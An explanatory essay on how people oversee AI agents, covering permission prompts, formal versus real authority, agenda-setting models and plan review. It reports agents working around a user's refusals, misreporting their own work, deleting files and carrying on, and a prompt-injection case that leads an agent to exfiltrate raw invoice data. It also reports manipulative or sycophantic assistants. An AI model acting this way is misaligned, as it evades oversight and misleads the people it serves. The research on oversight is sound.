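The agent may have no more information than the developer about what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* tested this with 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code for style errors, also deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. Codex asked for permission to run the commands outside its sandbox, a restricted environment, but the researchers did not count this as prevention because the prompts showed only the commands, not their effects.

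The researchers then gave Claude Code a file system that listed the changes after each command. Claude Code undid the damage itself in 8 of the 11 projects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. In one, it noted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but treated this as normal. The file system held back every change until the user accepted it, so a person could still have rejected the harmful changes in these three projects. No human reviewers took part, so the test does not show whether anyone would have rejected them.

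### 290 reports of agents misusing files

For evidence from ordinary use, the same researchers collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83, more than a quarter of the total, as weaknesses without demonstrated impact.

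The researchers first analysed 100 reports by hand to define labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes, and the model contributed to 168 reports, the software around it to 218, and user review to 105.

Of the 105 user-review reports, the researchers coded 80 as "auto-approved", meaning that users had let the agent act without prompts, and 31 as "uninformative approval", meaning that the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. At least six reports received both codes. Most of the reports concern people who had stopped answering prompts, not people who had misjudged one. The researchers conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, which would make poor information an indirect cause of many of the 80 as well. This is plausible,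 but the reports can't establish it without a comparison group of users who had better prompts.

The 31 reports also can't show how risky it is to approve an opaque command, because nobody counted the opaque commands that users approved without harm. A public report usually requires someone to have noticed a problem, so the sample excludes thefts that nobody discovered. In the reports of harm and attacks that recorded whether users noticed the harm, 83 per cent of users noticed it immediately. About 8 per cent remained unaware, typically of stolen credentials, and security researchers reported these cases.

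### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes even a complete description of an action doesn't show that the action is forbidden, because the reason lies in an earlier action. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A user could approve every action separately, with an approval frequency of 100 per cent, and still miss the violation.

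Hossain and colleagues propose consequence-oriented approval, in which people judge the combined effect of a sequence of actions. Their system records the agent's actual tool calls and does not rely on the agent's account of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent makes a file *z′* from inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the recorded ancestry *L*(*z′*) includes everything in

*L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*),

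so report.csv remains linked to the raw invoices even if the agent renames or copies it. Before a consequential action, the system compares the predicted effect with the user's instructions.

The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. It also includes a single statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action violates the restriction, because the statement does not call it a violation.

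In the experiment on review times described earlier, the 80 volunteers each used one of four displays. Each figure below comes from 120 decisions by 20 people.

| Display | What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Acceptable requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% |
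| Chronological log | Also the user's instructions and all earlier events, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The approval rate for violations was 30.8 points lower with the last display than with the first. Adding facts accounts for 22.5 points of this drop, and arranging them better accounts for the other 8.3. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the estimated reduction from the better arrangement was 7.9 points, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The experiment therefore provides stronger support for giving reviewers more relevant facts than for this particular arrangement.

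People with the fuller displays also refused more acceptable requests, so part of the improvement might reflect greater caution. The pooled decisions give a *d′* of about 1.3 for the conventional prompt and 1.8 for the consequence display, so reviewers with the consequence display were better at telling violations from acceptable requests. They were also more inclined to refuse (*c* was about 0.19, compared with 0.75 for the conventional prompt).

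The consequence display did not help with every kind of violation. When a violation depended on links across several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the consequence display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitoring system identified 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. When its records were incomplete, it caught 64 per cent of violations that depended on earlier actions, down from 86 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they recommend testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries. They did not preregister their analysis, and half of the requests in the experiment were malicious, a much larger share than reviewers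 would normally see.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who can overrule a subordinate has formal authority, but if the manager knows too little to use that power and approves every proposal, the subordinate has real authority.

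In their model, a manager and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed manager picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* is greater than 0 and at most 1, and measures how well his favourite project serves her interests. If *g*(*E*) is her cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

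*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the cases in which the manager is uninformed and approves the subordinate's proposal. Its probability measures his real authority:

real authority of the subordinate = (1 − *E*)*e*.

Approving is rational for her in these cases because refusing would bring her nothing and choosing another project blindly could bring a large loss, while the proposal is worth *αB* on average. The model therefore predicts that even a manager who is neither tired nor careless will approve without review.

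Suppose a developer supervises one coding agent and learns enough to judge 80 per cent of its tasks independently, while the agent finds a workable solution for 90 per cent. The agent's real authority is (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.18, so its choice prevails unchecked in 18 per cent of tasks. The developer then takes on four agents with the same total attention and can judge only 20 per cent of each agent's tasks independently. Each agent's real authority rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although the developer must still approve every proposal.

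The developer may still be better off. If *α* is 0.8, the expected value of a task, not counting the effort of checking, falls from 0.944*B* to 0.776*B*, but four agents together produce about 3.1*B*. An employer might reasonably accept less control in return for more output. Aghion and Tirole find that this kind of overload increases a subordinate's real authority, and that urgency has a similar effect because it leaves the manager less time to investigate.

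The approval rate would not reveal the change in authority reliably. In a simple version of the model, *α* is the probability that both parties prefer the same project. The manager overrules a proposal only when she is informed and they disagree, so

approval rate = 1 − *E*(1 − *α*).

The developer with four agents would approve 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent, of proposals. A developer with one agent that shared their preferences more closely (*E* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.95) would also approve 96 per cent. Yet the agent's real authority would be 0.72 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often managers overrule subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail.

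They also report that a growing number of legal specialists think liability should reflect real authority, so that a director who oversees few activities bears more liability than one who oversees many. By that standard, the developer with four agents would bear less responsibility for each approval than the developer with one. Under the tracing condition, some of the responsibility might instead lie with whoever gave one person four agents to supervise.

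### Where the comparison with companies fails

Later work has applied the distinction to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. But *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that theories like Aghion and Tirole's largely predate modern AI and don't consider organisations in which an AI model is one of the decision-makers. Several of these theories' assumptions fit AI agents badly.

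If the subordinate has not learned what the projects are worth, he says so and recommends doing nothing, because a blind choice might hurt him too. But AI agents often act without knowing the effects, as Claude Code did in the tests with hidden damage. In the file reports that recorded how an agent reacted to harm, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. A developer who approves a proposal because "the agent must have checked" may be relying on knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

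The model also assumes that an uninformed manager gains on average by accepting a proposal. This may hold for most of a coding agent's requests, but not for one that an attacker has planted. The model includes only the manager and the subordinate, so no outsider can change what the subordinate proposes. The human subordinate puts less effort into investigating when he expects his manager to overrule him, because he has private motives that an AI agent lacks. How closer review affects an AI agent's work would have to be tested separately.

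Aghion and Tirole discuss an exception that is useful for permission prompts. If some projects would harm the manager and the subordinate can prove that his would not, she can refuse to approve anything without that proof. Her right to refuse then gives her some control even though she is uninformed. The developer could likewise refuse to run setup.py until the agent displays the script and the files it would change. The agent's assurance that the script is safe would not be enough, because the developer can't verify it.

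*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate a recommendation. A prompt with only "allow" and "refuse" buttons lets the person do at most the last of these.

### Whether showing more is enough

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues partly supports having agents show people more of what they do, since adding facts was followed by a large fall in wrong approvals. But participants made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and those with either of the two fullest displays reported a much higher workload. People who use agents every day may not keep up that effort.

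Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' interviews and survey tried to follow what their agents were doing. Of 115 survey respondents, 74 per cent checked the agent's changes by hand and 67 per cent read its reasoning traces, logs or record of steps, but many sometimes skipped the reasoning. One interviewee said that following it too closely made him "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it. Another found the history of operations hard to validate. Salerno and colleagues conclude that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and that tools should make the important parts easier to find.

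People may also overestimate what they have understood. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 63 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the 18 interviewees described only partial understanding or none. One approved an action expecting a particular result, then watched the agent do something else. These are self-reports from volunteers, and the survey offered fixed answers while the interviews asked open questions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

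*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Microsoft that tested whether a better display solves the problem. The researchers first watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. One participant used it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. More log entries of the same kind would not have helped, because the agent's account of its own work was wrong.

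Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Across the studies, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but it shows that speed and confidence are poor evidence that a display works.

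*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that the commercial agents often required users either to answer frequent prompts or to rely on an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control. A developer who finds the prompts uninformative can therefore avoid them mainly by switching to a reviewer whose decisions are even harder to inspect.

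Of the 107 practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study who answered the questions on permissions, 46 per cent wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a visual map of every place the agent had been and what it had seen there. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action. For setup.py, a useful prompt might list the files the script would change, the computers it would contact and the backups available. The software would have to get this information by inspecting the script or running it in isolation, because the agent may not have it.

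Respondents could choose several answers, and 58 per cent wanted lasting records or audit logs. These records could help an employer work out afterwards what an agent had read and what the developer had approved, as the tracing condition requires, but they would come too late to stop a leaked password from reaching an attacker.

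## How the agent shapes the choices put to the human

An approver who is rested, has plenty of time and knows exactly what each action would do can still end up with a result they would not have chosen. They can catch harmful proposals, but the agent may already have shaped the choice by deciding when to ask, which options to show, how to word them and how to divide the work into steps.

The report-writing agent in Feng and colleagues' scale illustrates how an agent can shape its user's choices. Suppose the user needs two pages of prose for her board. At L3, the agent asks what the report needs to do, and she can tell it. At L4, the agent proposes bullet points, so she has to turn down a format that would more or less do and then choose from the agent's alternatives, which may not include prose. The L4 agent also shows her its plan only for information and picks its own datasets, which probably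 affect the report's conclusions more than the format does. As *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out, keeping the final choice over something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

### When the agent asks

A holiday assistant might book a non-refundable flight to one town and then ask its user to choose a hotel. The user can pick any hotel there, but switching to another town would mean losing the fare. If the assistant had asked about the town first and then chosen the hotel itself, it would have asked just as many questions and left the user with a more important decision.

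When an agent asks for approval can also depend on instructions that its user never sees. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two language models whose system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, included the sentence "Some actions need approval." The researchers replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions singled out by the rules or the user's request need approval. Needless requests fell by 60 per cent, from 278 to 112 in 1,920 test runs. Neither the number of requests about actions that did need approval (1,030 and 1,015) nor the number of unauthorised actions changed much.

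Asking early is not always better, because a recommendation can influence someone who has not yet formed a view. Mitchell and colleagues call this anchoring bias and report that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. The user who needed prose might never have thought of asking for prose if she had first seen a proposal for bullet points.

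### Which options it shows

A shopper who asks an AI assistant for a kettle may get a shortlist of two and buy one of them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents an economic model of this case. Shoppers in the model compare two products with or without the assistant, so the assistant changes which products they compare but not how many. The assistant ranks products by their true value to the shopper, which makes the shortlist helpful. If it ranked them by the seller's commission instead, the shopper would still compare two kettles and make the final decision.

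Suppose the coding agent has ten possible plans for repairing the web shop and shows the developer three, picked at random. The developer's favourite will be missing 70 per cent of the time. The harm is often modest, because the best plan shown is on average between the developer's second and third choice. But in 29 per cent of cases, none of the developer's top three plans appears.

An agent that knows the developer's ranking could influence the choice much more by selecting the shortlist deliberately. It could get any of the developer's top eight plans chosen by showing it with two plans that the developer likes less. The developer would compare three real plans and pick the best, but the agent would have determined the result.

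Some agents already write the options their users choose from. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can send users multiple-choice questions when a task has several valid approaches.

Some evidence suggests that letting agents select options makes people's choices more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared people's own choices with choices that AI agents curated for them. A generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own. Most of the personalised agents did little to preserve differences in how unusual people's choices were. This is a bad sign under the tracking condition, because people with different tastes should get different results.

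Other parties can influence the shortlist too. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), the way websites and apps present options shapes agents' decisions much as it shapes people's. A shop's website might therefore affect which kettles the agent shows the shopper.

### One option, take it or leave it

A shortlist can have only one option. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this case for local referendums on public spending. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent, called the agenda setter, wants the largest possible budget and decides what to put to the vote. If the voters reject the proposal, spending falls back to a level fixed by law. The voters can't get the budget they like best by holding out for it, because only the agenda setter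 can propose one.

The same model can describe a developer and a coding agent. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how much of the web shop's code to change, where 0 means leaving the shop broken and 10 means rewriting everything. The developer wants 4, and dislikes a change that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. Refusing leaves the shop at 0, four points from what the developer wants. A change of 8 is also four points away, and Romer and Rosenthal count indifference as a yes, so the developer accepts anything up to 8. An agent inclined towards changes of size 8 proposes 8, and the developer approves it every time.

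In general, if the developer wants *v* and refusal leaves a lower value *q*, they accept a proposal *x* whenever

|*x* − *v*| ≤ |*q* − *v*|,

so the largest change they accept is 2*v* − *q*. The worse the result of refusing, the more the agent can get approved:

| Result if the developer refuses | Largest change they accept | What the agent proposes | Distance from the 4 they want |
|---|---|---|---|
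| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The agent needs no motive for this. Its training might, for example, have rewarded rewrites that look thorough. The developer is also informed, unlike the uninformed manager who leaves real authority to a subordinate. Even a detection rate of 100 per cent would not help, because accepting 8 is no worse for the developer than refusing. The log would record human approval for every change, even though the developer ended up no better off than if the shop had stayed broken.

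Applying the tracking test means asking whether the outcome would have differed if the developer had wanted something else. If they had wanted 3, the agent could have gone no higher than 6, and if they had wanted 2, no higher than 4. Below 4, the outcome responds to their wishes but is always twice what they want. If they had wanted 5, 7 or even 10, the agent would still have proposed 8 and they would still have accepted it. Their right to refuse therefore limits the outcome only when they want less than 4.

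Romer and Rosenthal also found, in what they call a seemingly paradoxical result, that a large majority of voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without their approval, because a "no" vote then no longer means having no service at all. The same can be true of permission prompts. If the developer lets the agent make a change of size 2 without asking, refusing anything larger leaves the shop at 2 instead of 0. The largest change the developer would accept then falls from 8 to 6, so the result is closer to what they want even though less of the work requires their approval.

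These results assume that the agenda setter knows what the voters will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, studied a proposer who doesn't know this and can offer a menu. If the other party is more likely to want a small change than a large one, the proposer's best strategy is to offer everything from the status quo up to its own favourite. The agent would then offer any change from 0 to 8, and the developer would choose 4. The proposer offers less choice when the two parties are more likely to agree, because it has less reason to fear a refusal. An agent that has learned from hundreds of earlier approvals what its user will tolerate might therefore offer less choice than a new one. But both models describe a proposer that pursues its own aim strategically, and an AI agent may not do so.

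### How the agent words a choice

An assistant that manages someone's subscriptions could ask "Keep your premium benefits?" or "Pay £120 for another year?" Both questions concern the same renewal, but the first leaves out the price. The assistant could also make renewal the default by announcing that it will renew unless the user objects.

Research on human decisions found large effects of this kind long before AI agents existed. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) summarises two classic studies. In one, patients were far more likely to consent to a treatment when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate. In the other, participation in retirement plans rose from 49 to 86 per cent when American employers enrolled new staff automatically. The employers had changed the default, but employees could still leave the plan.

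Experiments with AI assistants have had more mixed results. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical problems with an assistant. Each problem had four possible responses, one good and three harmful. In emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, participants moved to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases when the assistant had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 per cent when it was neutral. Yet 86 per cent found the manipulative assistant helpful, about the same as for the neutral one. Participants knew all four options, so the difference came from the conversation and not from a missing choice. An approval prompt can likewise mislead a careful reader if its author intends it to.

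Sabour and colleagues instructed their assistant to influence people covertly, which most makers of assistants presumably don't do. A more common worry is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with and flatter users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested it with 1,500 people and 30 tasks, including investing money and sharing it with others. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding.

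The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not talked to the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected the opposite. A version of the AI designed to be more sycophantic brought people together less but did not drive them apart.

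This is reassuring about agreeable wording, but what it means for control depends on the task. When the AI makes people's choices more alike, those choices depend less on what each person first wanted. That is an improvement if the first leaning was a mistake, and the AI did make people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. In matters of taste or values, it could mean that people have less influence over the outcome.

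Advice can also have no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the experimenters would carry out the winner's decision with real money. They preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither changed how they split the prize.

The large effect in Sabour and colleagues' trial came from an assistant with a hidden aim, and the choices were hypothetical. The two later experiments used assistants with no hidden aim, and neither found that the assistants pushed people further towards what they already favoured. Wording may therefore matter most when an agent is inclined towards something its user does not want.

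### How the agent divides the work

A kitchen fitter might get a customer's permission to tear out the old kitchen, then name the price of the new one after the old one is gone. The customer agrees to both steps, but refusing the price would leave them without a kitchen.

Suppose the shop's old checkout still works, but slowly, and rates 3 on the scale from 0 to 10. A developer who wants 4 would accept a proposal rated as high as 5. If the agent first gets approval to remove the old checkout, refusing its next proposal leaves the shop at 0, so the developer will accept anything up to 8. A developer who saw the whole plan would refuse the removal, but might approve it when judging each step separately. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the result of a refusal, and the official can't change it. An agent that decides the order of the steps can make that result worse for the developer.

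*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals to a group that votes by majority. Under broad conditions, the setter gets exactly what she wants if there are enough rounds, even when the voters foresee every later proposal, because at each stage some majority prefers where the process is heading to the alternative. This result doesn't carry over to a single approver with a veto, because that person can refuse to move away from the plan they like best. One developer who looks ahead is therefore better protected than a committee, provided that the agent has not already removed the developer's preferred plan.

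Dividing the work can also hide its overall effect, as with the invoice rows meant for the auditor. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw the complete log still approved 36 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 25 per cent of those visible in the request itself. The difference may be due to chance, since the percentages are based on only 80 and 40 decisions respectively.

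### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an agent's request may not stop the action the human objects to. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging with it. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued by another route. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

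Salerno and colleagues report that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal, and that users often want this, for example when the agent can finish a task without seeing sensitive data. But a developer who chooses "refuse" may want only to stop the agent from reading a file of passwords, or may want to rule out every approach that requires a password. A prompt with one "refuse" button can't record which the developer meant.

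This also changes the value of a refusal in the model of agenda control. The developer compared the agent's proposal with a known result, such as leaving the shop at 0. If the agent keeps going after a refusal, the result is its next attempt, which may be better or worse and may not need approval. One interview cannot show how often this happens, but it shows why counting refusals may overstate how much humans have prevented.

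### When narrowing the options helps

An agent that never narrowed the options would be of little use. A developer who had to study all ten repair plans, or a user who had to pick every dataset for a report, would be doing much of the work they wanted to delegate.

Narrowing people's choices can also produce better decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out next. An AI agent scored the squares, and the system let players choose only among those with scores close to the best. With the best degree of narrowing, players did about 30 per cent better than players who could choose any burning square, and 2.3 per cent better than the AI agent on its own. People still contributed something, although they could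 not choose a square the system had excluded.

However, the players and the AI both wanted to save as much of the forest as possible, while the developer and the agent in the model of agenda control want different things. Straitouri and colleagues could also measure how each degree of narrowing affected the score and choose the degree that scored best. In ordinary work there may be no agreed score, and the user's wishes may be the only standard. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes from one toy game.

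An agent that narrows the options helps the human if the human can reopen them and can refuse with little downside. Without these protections, narrowing can become capture, in which the human approves everything but the agent's disposition largely determines the result.

If the developer can ask for three more of the ten plans, the chance that they have not seen their favourite falls from 70 to 40 per cent, and after another three it falls to 10 per cent. On the scale from 0 to 10, a developer who can tell the agent to make a change of 4 no longer has to choose between 8 and nothing. Anthropic's documentation describes how an application can let a user reject an action and say why, suggest an alternative, or send a completely new instruction.

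A developer can refuse a rewrite with little harm if the old checkout stays online until the new one works, or if there is time to try again. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which unlimited chances to reconsider severely limit the agenda setter's power. They note that a setter can therefore gain by inventing a deadline. An hour before a sale starts, a developer may accept a rewrite they would have sent back a week earlier.

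The ability to suggest alternatives and the ability to refuse a plan without harm each protect a developer less without the other. A developer who can suggest alternatives may still accept the agent's first plan if the shop is losing orders every minute. If refusing does no harm but the developer can't describe the plan they want, they may refuse plan after plan without getting it.

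## Control exercised without approving each action

A human can exercise some control over an AI agent without approving each action. For example, a developer can tell a coding agent to make a smaller change or withhold the password to the live database. A human can also set rules beforehand, review the agent's plan, answer its questions, interrupt it, or inspect the record afterwards. Whether these methods can replace frequent approval depends on how well they work.

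People already use these methods, though unevenly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most of them at the researchers' company, Microsoft. The developers wrote rules, planned work with their agents and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents work.

### Rules set beforehand

A rule influences the agent before it proposes anything and can apply to thousands of actions. One of the developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Unlike a reviewer, such a list works as well on the two-hundredth call of the day as on the first.

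How firmly a rule binds an agent depends on what enforces it. If the software around the model blocks the deletion of a folder, the model can't delete it. If the rule is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it, and one developer reported that agents sometimes follow instructions and sometimes stray from them. Rules also fail in cases their author didn't foresee. A ban on deleting the folder of customer orders doesn't stop an agent from overwriting the files inside it. Some people never write any rules, and one of the developers used the default mode and had hardly changed the settings.

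### Reviewing a plan

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and drafts a plan before it changes anything. The user can send the plan back for revision while changing direction is still easy. The user can also influence the combined effect of many steps, which tends to be hard to see from separate permission prompts.

But people can hurry through plans as they do through prompts. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing straight through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes later or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

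A careful reader may also miss a plan's assumptions. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki.

Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from the plans they had been given. Yet several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed assumed the plan accurately described what the agent had done, and reviewed it instead of the work. In that case, neither the plan approval nor the later review catches an agent's departure from the plan.

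Experiments on involving users in planning have found mixed effects. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people who took part in planning helped to fix poor plans but sometimes made good ones worse, and doing so did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the agent's reliability. Felder and colleagues built a tool that shows a plan's assumptions, along with any evidence for them, and lets the user comment on each part. Sixteen developers compared it with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, they reported greater control and made more requests about how the software should behave and how to verify it, but they also took longer. Their sense of control is weaker evidence than the content of their requests, since participants in Yan's experiment also felt in control while approving 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

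The figures that Anthropic published in August 2026, with users of Claude Code rejecting 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single permission requests, might suggest that people judge plans better. But a plan contains many decisions, and the user may reject it because of any one of them. Suppose that users gave every decision the same scrutiny and objected to 3 per cent of them. A plan with 16 independent decisions would then contain at least one they objected to with a probability of

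1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39.

The whole difference could therefore arise without users taking any extra care. Rejecting a plan is also easier than refusing a command, because no work has begun and the user can ask for a new version, while refusing a command interrupts a task under way. Many rejections may reflect a preference for another design rather than concern about harm.

Rejection rates also vary between products. In an earlier deployment of a system called HULA, engineers approved 82 per cent of the plans it successfully generated, according to Felder and colleagues. The rates can't show whether HULA's plans were better or its engineers were less demanding. To compare how well people judge plans and commands, researchers would need the detection rate and the false refusal rate for each.

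### Questions and interruptions

Once an agent is working, a human can influence it by answering its questions or by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, is the largest study of both. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's public API, the interface through which other companies build agents on its models. The unit in Claude Code is the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. To protect privacy, Claude itself classified the interactions, including the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the pauses in 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were:

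| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was too slow, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clear up a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
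| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude stopped, it was asking for approval only 11 per cent of the time. Users can shape the work more by choosing between approaches or clarifying a request than by clicking "allow", but an approval count would leave out both the choices and the clarifications.

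However, the agent decides when to ask and usually which answers to offer. This kind of control fails if the agent is confident but wrong, or if it leaves out the best option. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

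An interruption depends instead on someone watching the agent and noticing a problem. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes by early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. An interruption can stop a long rewrite halfway, but not an email that has already gone out. Stopping an agent also may not put it back on course. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent in the middle of a task didn't work, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

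People interrupt agents mostly to correct the direction of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, selected by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34 per cent selected a risky or destructive command.

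Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but an independent dataset shows the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies cover different groups of users and may define a question differently.

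In the same logs, users much more often influenced the agent after it had finished its turn. They pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Neither approval frequency nor the interruption rate includes this pushback.

### A change of strategy or a loss of oversight

Anthropic also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without manual approval, in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

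Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If people were simply losing interest in oversight, we would expect them to interrupt less. Among Anthropic's own staff, less intervention accompanied better results. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

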